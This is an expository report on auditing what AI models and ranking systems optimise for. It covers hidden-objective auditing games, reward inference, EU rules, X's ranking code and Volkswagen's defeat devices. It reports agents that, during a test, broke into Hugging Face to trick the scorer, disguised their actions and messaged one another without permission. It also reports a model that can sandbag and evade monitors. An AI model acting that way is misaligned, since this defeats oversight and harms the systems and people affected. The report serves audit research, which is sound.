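In the 2025 game, the team without the training data failed. In AuditBench, an investigator did best with black-box tools, but AuditBench did not offer the training data as a tool. Its results therefore compare black-box tools with access to internals, and don't measure the value of access to training data, which mattered most in 2025. The winning team in the 2025 game did use the model's internals, but mainly to find the right documents, which a search could also have found.

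The best tool in AuditBench may also have worked partly by recovering training data. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when given raw text to continue. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained this way, but its advantage was much smaller on models trained on demonstrations.

The tasks also differed, since AuditBench required only a description of what the model did, while the teams in 2025 had to explain why it did it. Reporting that a model flatters its users, for example, does not establish whether it does so to keep them talking, to win good ratings or to sell them something.

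Some of these "black-box" tools also need more access than the term suggests. A customer using a chat window usually cannot write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the chat format, so a regulator with an ordinary account would be limited to the first row of the table. Even wider black-box access may be insufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which it was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

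All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates are true positive rates. They don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The investigator was allowed ten guesses, so a "successful" run may also contain nine wrong ones. Such a run can give a regulator good leads, but it is poor evidence against a company.

How well implanted behaviours represent natural ones depends on how the natural ones arise. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so their test models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged gradually from many sources. But a model with an accidental fault may never have been trained to conceal it. The closest natural match to the test models is probably an assistant that a company deliberately trains to favour its own products. The company could train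 it on demonstrations and penalise replies that mention the reason. AuditBench's investigator did worst on the models that combined those two kinds of training.

### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

An auditor can apply inverse reinforcement learning to a model's answers to estimate the reward that would explain them, instead of looking for a suspicious behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the training objective and could check whether their method recovered it.

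The method uses pairs of texts, where o⁺ is output from the trained model and o⁻ is output from the model before that training. It converts each text into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and looks for weights on those numbers that make the reward R(o⁺) higher than R(o⁻). If x is the difference R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. A pair in the wrong order therefore raises the loss by twice as much as a pair in the right order with an equally large difference lowers it.

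The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The conditions were favourable, however, because half of the 1,500 sentences in the training pool were toxic and the experiment was designed to supply perfect demonstrations. A deployed model's answers would rarely divide so neatly between the two classes.

The ambiguity that inverse reinforcement learning theory predicts also appeared. Eight of the 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model performed similarly well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits a new model. It is a problem for an auditor, who is trying to identify the one objective the company used in training.

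Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, a later project by some of the same researchers, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They treat each answer as a one-off choice, like a hotel site that doesn't plan ahead, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum:

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

Here φ(o) is a list of numbers that describes the text o, and θ is the list of unknown weights. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The probability that the trained model's answer is better than the original model's is then

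P(o⁺ is better | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

where α sets how strongly differences in reward affect the preference. The hotel site that picked at random between two offers followed the same rule. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives the likelihood, and

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ).

A wide posterior means that many rewards still fit the data. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They divide the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next.

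They tested the method on seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion weights, all trained to reduce toxicity, and also tried two of the Llama models on helpfulness. For toxicity, the recovered reward ordered the pairs correctly 75% of the time on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 77% on one with 8 billion, compared with 50% by chance. For helpfulness, both figures were about 73%.

The posterior became much narrower over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as direct evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. Their approximation weakens that evidence. Suppose that whenever training made a model's answers more polite, it increased their praise for the company's products by the same amount. The data might show that the weights on politeness and praise add up to 2, but weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 would fit equally well. If the prior for each weight has a standard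 deviation of 1, the exact posterior for each keeps a standard deviation of about 0.7, however many pairs the auditor collects. The approximation leaves out the correlation between the weights, so its estimates would approach 1 and 1 while their standard deviations kept shrinking.

A more convincing test was to retrain the original model with the recovered reward. The reward recovered after one round of data was so poor that the retrained Llama model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The recovered reward was therefore a usable substitute on that kind of prompt, though a different reward could have passed the same test.

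An auditor can also use the posterior to tell when not to trust its reward estimates. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty in the reward distinguished the affected answers from clean ones far better than a toxicity score did.

Using this method on a commercial assistant would be harder. The auditor needs answers from the model before and after the training being examined, and often only the company has the earlier version. The result describes what that training changed, so an aim already present in the earlier version could go unnoticed. The researchers also knew which objective to look for, and toxicity is visible in the text. An auditor might not be able to detect a preference for hotels that pay commission from any single answer without knowing which hotels pay it.

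### Inferring motives from transcripts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, gives investigators a kind of record that the Trivago experts did not have. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions.

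METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the agents' aim. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine of its researchers. They relied mainly on two sets of records.

| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
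|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The actions and full written reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs | Most lacked a small part, and about 7% included actions that the agents had disguised |
| Message board | Over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another without permission | A small share of messages went through other channels |

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, lists this as the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials.

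The order of events supports this reading. Two days before the attack, the agents had already found a general way to produce the answers, so stolen answers would have added little. But they had read a paper about the test, and in their written reasoning and later actions they took for granted that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

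The agents kept going because of their mistaken belief, which we know about from the reasoning in their transcripts. Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has a different aim or has made an error, so without that reasoning an investigator could easily have concluded that the agents were pursuing something other than a high score, since they had a simple way to get one and didn't use it.

Still, attributing a single motive to about 700 agents is a simplification. Some received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour. Its conclusion about the attack describes the group's effective objective more than the motive of each agent.

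METR calls its answers preliminary and says it is less confident than it would be about a simpler incident. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, which could have made its reasoning look better than it was. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but could not rule it out. The disguised actions were all small and obvious tests, though METR notes that a successful enough deception might leave no trace in a transcript.

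OpenAI chose the transcripts with keyword searches and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A more serious limitation is that the investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could not test whether new agents would still look for a way to trick the scorer after being told how it really worked. If those agents had simply submitted their answers, METR's explanation would have been much stronger.

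### How much written reasoning can prove

A model's written reasoning is most useful when it contains something that the developers would not want to find. METR (2025) detected models cheating on its tests by simple monitoring of their chains of thought. It concluded that the models were aware that users did not want them to cheat, which ruled out the explanation that they had misunderstood the task.

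Even an admission needs checking. In AuditBench, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. If a travel assistant's reasoning mentions commission, for example, an auditor can change the commissions, as on the hotel site, and see whether the recommendations change with them.

The absence of an admission is weaker evidence than an admission, and it becomes weaker as models gain control over what they write. Suppose a model that favours hotels that pay commission mentions the commission in its reasoning for 60% of its recommendations. If the recommendations are independent, an auditor who reads the reasoning for five of them has about a 1% chance of finding no mention, so finding none would be strong evidence that the model has no such aim. If the model mentions commission only 5% of the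 time, that chance is 77%, and the auditor learns almost nothing from finding none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the new model's "monitorability" is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the model's score on a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

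In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results make Astra's written reasoning less reliable evidence that it has no hidden objective, though they don't show that it has one.

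Training could also remove the evidence of an aim without removing the aim. Anthropic did this on purpose in its auditing game, and a company might do it by accident if it penalised reasoning that mentioned commissions while still rewarding sales. An auditor who relies on chains of thought would need to know whether the company had trained the model to write them in a particular way.

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is trying to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, but also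 that its results show why it is important to develop ways to audit models without relying on chains of thought.

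## What documents, source code and powers of inspection add

From December 2027, companies that supply certain high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to state in their technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. Annex IV of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, also requires them to explain their main design choices, justify their performance metrics, describe the changes they make over the system's life, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

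A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, one of the Act's high-risk uses, might write that the software is designed to optimise for future job performance. If the company trained it on managers' past ratings of their staff, those ratings are only a proxy for performance, and the software may have learned whom managers liked. The statement would still be true as a description of the design. Similarly, the developers of the game-playing agent that ran past the coin could truthfully have recorded that they designed it to reach the coin. Annex IV also does not specify which sense of "optimise" applies, so a company could describe its training objective and omit the metric it uses to decide which versions to launch.

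The record is useful mainly because it commits the company to a claim about what the system optimises for before any dispute begins. A regulator can then compare the claim with the test reports in the same file. If the company claimed to optimise for new employees' performance, but every report measures how quickly recruiters fill vacancies and none measures performance, the company will have to explain the omission.

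This file is for national authorities, not the public, and a rejected applicant has no right under the Act to see it. Under Article 74, the authorities can also demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

Annex XI also requires the documentation for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to cover what the model is designed to optimise for, where applicable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Companies that build products on such a model receive separate information under Annex XII.

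| Record | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex IV | High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex XI | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 introduced the two later dates, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* sets out. Without the amendments, the stand-alone systems would have had to comply from August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. No company has therefore had to produce an Annex IV record yet, and it is hard to know how specific the records will be.

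### A published objective: X's ranking formula

X offers a better idea of what a detailed statement of an objective looks like. In March 2023, while still called Twitter, it published much of its ranking code and, in a separate file, the weights it used to rank posts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The core of it is

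score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight on that action. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a vendor's guide for people who post on X, lists ten weights.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reply, and the post's author engages with the reply | 75 |
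| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| React negatively, for example by asking to see less | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

In an invented example, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same viewer has a 4% chance of liking a political argument, a 4% chance of replying to it and a 0.05% chance of reporting it. If every other prediction is zero, the photo scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235 and the argument scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 − 0.0005 × 369 = 0.376. The argument therefore ranks above the photo, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo.

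X published working weights again in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that X's ranking model, Phoenix, was by then making about sixty predictions for each post. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply now had a weight of 5 and a report −234. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20. Social Media Today gives about the same figures for replies and copied links.

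| Post | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Political argument | 0.376 | 0.103 |

The two posts swap places although neither they nor the viewer has changed. An auditor who used the 2023 weights to explain a 2026 feed would predict the wrong order for them.

The formula also shows a change that would have been hard to detect from feeds alone. In 2023, Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter did not seem to predict whether people would pause on a post while scrolling, because people pause on things they would never choose to share. In the 2026 weights, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to the score. If the prediction is in plain seconds, a predicted 25 seconds of viewing adds as much as a predicted 20% chance of a like.

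A large weight may reflect how rare an action is, not only how much X values it. JOPR points out that, according to the code, rare actions need large weights to have any noticeable effect on the score. If the average chance of a like is 2% and the average chance of a reply is 0.2%, weights of 0.5 and 5 make each contribute 0.01, even though the reply's weight is ten times larger. An auditor therefore needs to know how often people take each action before deciding which one matters most to the ranking. Some users divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. This is wrong because the weights multiply one viewer's predicted behaviour, not the number of likes and reports a post has already received.

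The weighted sum also doesn't determine the final order on its own. X multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the feed by 0.625. If the holiday photo is its author's second post, its score falls from 0.150 to 0.094, and the political argument ranks first again. X may also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it can move posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. This last step serves advertisers, although no weight in the formula refers to them.

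### What the code leaves open

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed contained a higher share of conservative posts than its chronological feed. The published formula cannot explain this, because none of the weights mentioned here refers to politics. A political preference could come from the model's predictions, from how X selects posts before ranking them, or from the filters that remove posts. To reproduce a real post's score, an auditor would also need the model's predictions for a particular viewer, which depend on that viewer's activity on X.

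In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much an outsider can learn from code alone. They studied the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in September 2025. They started with the code that assembles a user's feed and worked backwards, tracing each decision to the data and programs behind it. For each piece of code, they checked that the feed used it and noted whether a reader could see both its logic and its settings, only its logic, only that the system calls it, or only its name.

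Tracing X's released code ended 13 times at something that the running code needs but the release does not contain, including the ranking models, the definitions of labels that X's language model Grok attaches to posts, and the settings that turn whole components on or off. The release included 30 ranking weights, but all were set to 0.0, a placeholder that X replaces with real values when the system runs. A reader could therefore learn which kinds of engagement X was able to reward, but not which ones it rewarded.

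In its 2023 code, X multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Narayanan explained that this did not mean subscribers reached two to four times as many people, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see. By 2025 the multipliers had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. But the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input, and it could have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore them. The lack of an explicit boost in the running code therefore did not show that payment had stopped affecting reach.

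Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and treat abandoned code as part of the current system. X's release included old code alongside the code in use, and the old code contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these as missing pieces of the current system if they had not checked whether anything still used them.

Source code can support a company's denial, at least for the parts of the system whose code is published. Grok labels posts by political inclination, among other things, and X's engineers wrote in a code comment that this label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer confirmed that no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release used the label. However, the code can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, and readers cannot tell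 from the release whether some unpublished system uses those counts.

Published code can also be out of date. Amnesty International (2025) assessed X using its publicly available algorithm, one year after the racist riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. X had not substantially updated that code since July 2023, so the assessment could describe the feed during the riots only if the relevant parts of the algorithm had not changed in the meantime.

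X began a new, rewritten repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. The August release filled the most obvious gap by adding the weights. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that it was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous release and that outside specialists reviewed it before publication. X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. It also began a trial in which some users can see the labels that limit the visibility of their own posts. This lets them check outcomes that the code alone cannot show, although only for themselves. (Whether the published code is the code that X runs is a separate question.)

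### Powers under the Digital Services Act

X chose what to publish, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders ways to obtain information that a platform would rather keep private. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as harm to elections or to children, and the Act lists the design of recommender systems among the causes.

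| Article | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Users | The main ranking parameters, in plain language |
| 37 | Independent auditors, whom the platform pays | What they need for a yearly check that it meets its duties under the Act |
| 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of the design and logic of the platform's algorithms |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data they need to study the risks |
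| 69 | The European Commission's inspectors | Premises, records and explanations from staff |
| 72 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Databases and algorithms, for monitoring |

A description under Article 27 is the easiest evidence to obtain and the least informative. A platform could have listed likes, replies and reports among its main parameters in both 2023 and 2026, and the description would not have shown users that the holiday photo and the political argument had swapped places in the ranking.

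Article 40 allows much more precise questions. It does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in Article 40(4) that excludes it. They also suggest requests that would be more useful than another copy of the code. For instance, researchers could ask X for the scores of matched posts with the author's subscription status switched on and off. Parkes took this approach with Trivago's algorithm. It would measure how paying for a subscription affects a post's score, which neither the code nor the feed reveals. Researchers could also ask for the history of X's experiments with paying users.

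Such requests were still fairly new in 2026. According to Bekavac and Mayer, platforms typically met their transparency duties with structured documents, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. They also cite a warning by Meßmer and Degeling that audits without concrete methods could become "audit-washing". Bekavac and Mayer's own study depended on code that X had provided voluntarily. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly, and that audit concerned news apps rather than a recommender system.

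The European Commission has enforced the right of access at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, which concerned researchers' access to data, X's advertising archive and the misleading design of its paid checkmark. None concerned ranking, so the decision did not establish what X's feed optimises for.

The Commission's powers of inspection and monitoring give it access to more than researchers can request. It could obtain the settings in use on a particular day and ask the engineers who chose them to explain their choices. That would fill the gap left by the 30 weights of 0.0 without making the values public.

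### What internal documents can prove

Even complete code would not show why a company made its decisions. Narayanan noted that only Twitter could know how much its boost increased subscribers' reach, and only if it had run a trial to measure this. Records of such trials also show what a company knew about a change when it decided whether to keep it.

In this invented example, an investigator obtains the records of four trials at a video service. The company says it optimises for user satisfaction, but the investigator suspects it optimises for time spent.

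| Trial | Change in time spent | Change in satisfaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +1% | Launch |
| 2 | +1% | −2% | Launch |
| 3 | −1% | +3% | Reject |
| 4 | −2% | −1% | Reject |

Trials 1 and 4 fit either aim. Trials 2 and 3 distinguish between them, because the company kept a change that made users less satisfied in trial 2 and dropped one that made them more satisfied in trial 3. Outside testing could not have provided the evidence from trial 3, because the public never saw the rejected version, and the code would not contain that evidence either.

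Four decisions would not prove that time spent was the company's real aim. The company may have been maximising advertising revenue, which tends to rise with viewing time, or may have rejected the third version because it was slow or expensive to run. A memo explaining each decision could rule out some of these explanations. So could a written target, such as an instruction to raise viewing time by 5% in a year, especially if managers' bonuses depended on it. Such documents are stronger evidence of what people at the company wanted than any analysis of outputs, and the judge in the Trivago case doubted that the ACCC had evidence of this kind.

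Documents also record past changes that users cannot reconstruct. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, *The Washington Post* analysed leaked Facebook documents and interviewed employees to establish how the company had changed the weights on emoji reactions, videos and different subjects over several years. Someone looking at a feed today could at best learn something about the current weights.

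X's 2026 code contains a small example of this, where X documented one change from start to finish. When two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to the other's original posts is 20 instead of 5. JOPR interprets this as an attempt to encourage conversation rather than a general boost for friends, because a friend's post gains little if the viewer is unlikely to reply. Without the code and its explanation, an auditor might have noticed only that friends' posts were appearing more often.

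Internal documents can mislead. One employee's email may express a view that nobody else shared, and a written target may never have affected the product. Leaked files and court exhibits are also chosen by people who usually want to prove something. A memo that sets a goal of more viewing time is therefore most convincing when records of product trials show that the company then launched the versions that increased it.

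### How much access should auditors have?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries may miss serious faults and cannot explain the ones they find. They say auditors also need "white-box" access, to the inside of the model, and "outside-the-box" access, to material such as code, documentation and details of how the company deploys the system.

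With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would bring out a suspected behaviour, instead of guessing at prompts. She can also examine the model's internal activity, or train a copy further to see whether it has abilities or behaviours it normally doesn't show. Outside-the-box access, such as access to documents and source code, helps her decide what to look for.

Studies of hidden objectives in language models give mixed evidence on whether access beyond outputs and logs helps. Access to training data mattered most in Anthropic's auditing game, but in AuditBench white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Human experts might have made better use of the white-box tools. The evidence is stronger for ranking systems, because no number of queries would have revealed Trivago's fees or X's 2025 weights.

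Companies object that such access would expose trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrecy explains many of the gaps in X's code, but point out that outsiders cannot judge whether any particular omission was justified. X weakened the argument for keeping weights secret when it published working values less than a year after releasing a version in which they were all zero. Another company might be harmed more by publishing its weights. But a regulator can examine a formula without publishing it, as the Australian court did when it heard the experts on Trivago's algorithm in closed session.

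The security objection is more persuasive for some parts of a system than for others. X said it withheld the Grok-based systems so that spammers and other bad actors could not use them to evade its rules, which is a real risk for a filter. In 2023, Narayanan responded to the same worry by arguing that platforms can detect manipulation and make their rankings more resistant to it. Releasing trained models can also reveal information about the users whose data went into them. An auditor could instead run her tests on the company's computers without taking a copy of the model, but she would then depend on the company to connect her to the right one.

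A stronger objection is that inspection takes a lot of work. X's code is spread across dozens of services, and the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI had to leave much of their reading to AI agents. But AI has also reduced the work of auditing code. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across X's files, and checked every claim against the code themselves.

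## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An auditor who reads a company's code, queries a copy of its model or studies its test results learns about the public service only if the public service runs the same system. All the inferences described so far assume that it does. On a hotel comparison site, that assumption could fail in at least five ways, most of them without dishonesty.

| What differs | How it could mislead an auditor | What would help |
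|---|---|---|
| Version | She tests in March, and the company raises the weight on commission in April | A log of versions, and repeated tests |
| Region | She tests from Sydney, and the site uses other weights in Perth | Tests from each market |
| User | New accounts get a standard ranking, and regular customers get a personal one | Records from real customers |
| Behaviour under test | The site recognises her searches and ranks them by price | Results the company cannot connect with the test |
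| Records | The log omits some of the searches that customers made | Comparison with customers' own screenshots |

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and that errors in data shared by platforms have undermined published research. Either could happen by accident, but the paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report of a deliberate case in Japan. Meta, which owns Facebook, tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner selection than the public did.

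### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the established case of a product that behaved differently when tested. Regulators measure emissions on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, which in the main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, the conditions are standardised and public so that independent parties can run the test fairly. These conditions also let a manufacturer's software detect when a test is under way.

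*In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, from the non-governmental International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), describes tests of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A team from West Virginia University fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them over five routes in California. The team also tested two of them on rollers in the state's laboratory. The relevant pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx). Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* names the cars.

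| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, within the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, within the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly country roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) reports one of the researchers saying that a difference of three to four times between emissions on the road and in the laboratory would not have surprised the team. The Jetta's results were far outside that range. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of the same roads, and ICCT said the inconsistency between the cars was a major factor in its decision to contact the regulators. However, the BMW's result on hilly roads shows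 that a large gap on one route can be weak evidence.

The road tests showed the gap but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated further and demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices". EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The case eventually covered about 590,000 American cars, from as early as the 2009 model year, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

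Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism in the engine software, which used conditions such as elapsed time and distance travelled to infer that a test was under way. They searched 926 versions of the software and flagged 406 potential defeat devices. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Their search tool looked for a device they already understood, so it could have missed one that worked differently.

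The method carries over well to software services. The researchers measured the same product inside and outside the official test, compared it with a similar product, and knew roughly how large a gap could arise without cheating. An auditor of a hotel site could compare the rankings it shows her with those it showed customers for the same searches at the same time. Cheating is easier on a website than in a car because the site can respond to each visitor separately, but an auditor can also search without identifying herself.

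On-road NOx measurements couldn't establish what the cars were optimising for when nobody was testing them, because the readings were consistent with two different accounts. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's soot filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, and the law required 120,000, so the company had reason to reduce wear on the filter. ICCT's director instead described a switch from low emissions to high efficiency.

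Regulators have since made their tests harder to predict. The EPA added screening for defeat devices a week after it accused Volkswagen, CARB announced enhanced testing of other manufacturers' diesel cars, and the European Union introduced tests on real roads from 2017. ICCT later analysed older European diesels and found NOx levels above its thresholds for "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. It interprets this as a sign that prohibited devices were likely. That inference depends on the thresholds ICCT chose, so it is weaker than the evidence against Volkswagen, which included an admission.

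### What an auditor can guarantee when answers may change

Theoretical work on dishonest companies mostly concerns the claim that a system approves members of two groups at similar rates, which is simpler than a claim about the system's objectives. Suppose a lender must keep the two approval rates within 10 percentage points of each other. An auditor sends it 200 applications from each group. The lender's model approves 120 from the first group (60%) and 98 from the second (49%), so the lender should fail by one point. If the lender recognises the audit, it can approve two more people from the second group and pass.

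Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues prove that the number of changes must be at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group,

which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The auditor's best defence is to know some of the model's real answers in advance, perhaps from ordinary customers, without the lender knowing which ones. If she knows five of the 400, her chance of catching either change is only about 2.5%. With 50, she would still miss both more than three times in four.

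Hiding which answers will count also helps. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the company answers a larger set of questions and cryptography conceals which answers the auditor reads. In their calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that hid half its gap. A company that doesn't know which answers will count has to make extra changes in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. The larger set alone doesn't make cheating more visible, because hiding one point takes the same proportion of changes, 10 in 2,000 applications or 2 in 400. The theorem used in the calculations gives a number of changes that would be enough, but fewer might also be enough, so the real improvement could be less than double. Where one group made up only about 8% of the data, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 known answers.

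An auditor who lacks the model's real answers may still have data on what the right answers are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that such data give no protection if the company has them too, because it can then choose answers that both look fair and agree with the data. Data the company lacks do help, but in the paper's experiments a company could still hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the number of questions rose from 100 to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings. In that setting, the task was recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Good models rarely get this wrong, so false answers stood out, whereas on harder tasks a company can pass them off as ordinary errors.

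Even if a company answers an audit truthfully, the audit may not constrain what it does next. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that replaces its model after such an audit. The new model must give the same answers if the auditor repeats the same questions, but its answers to other questions can change. How much they can change depends on the model's capacity, roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers.

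For a model that can fit every pattern, the difference between the groups' approval rates could afterwards lie anywhere in a range of width

2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested).

Before the audit, the difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Testing 10% of each group narrows the range only to 1.8, and no method of choosing the questions does better than random selection. In experiments on income data, linear models left a company little room to change its behaviour, while the highest-capacity tree-based models left it nearly the full range. The experiments did not include language models, but these can also fit very varied data, so an auditor should expect the same problem.

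A random sample of genuine answers still gives a sound estimate of how the model behaves on the day of the audit. To say anything about the following month, the auditor has to test again or confirm that the company is still using the same model.

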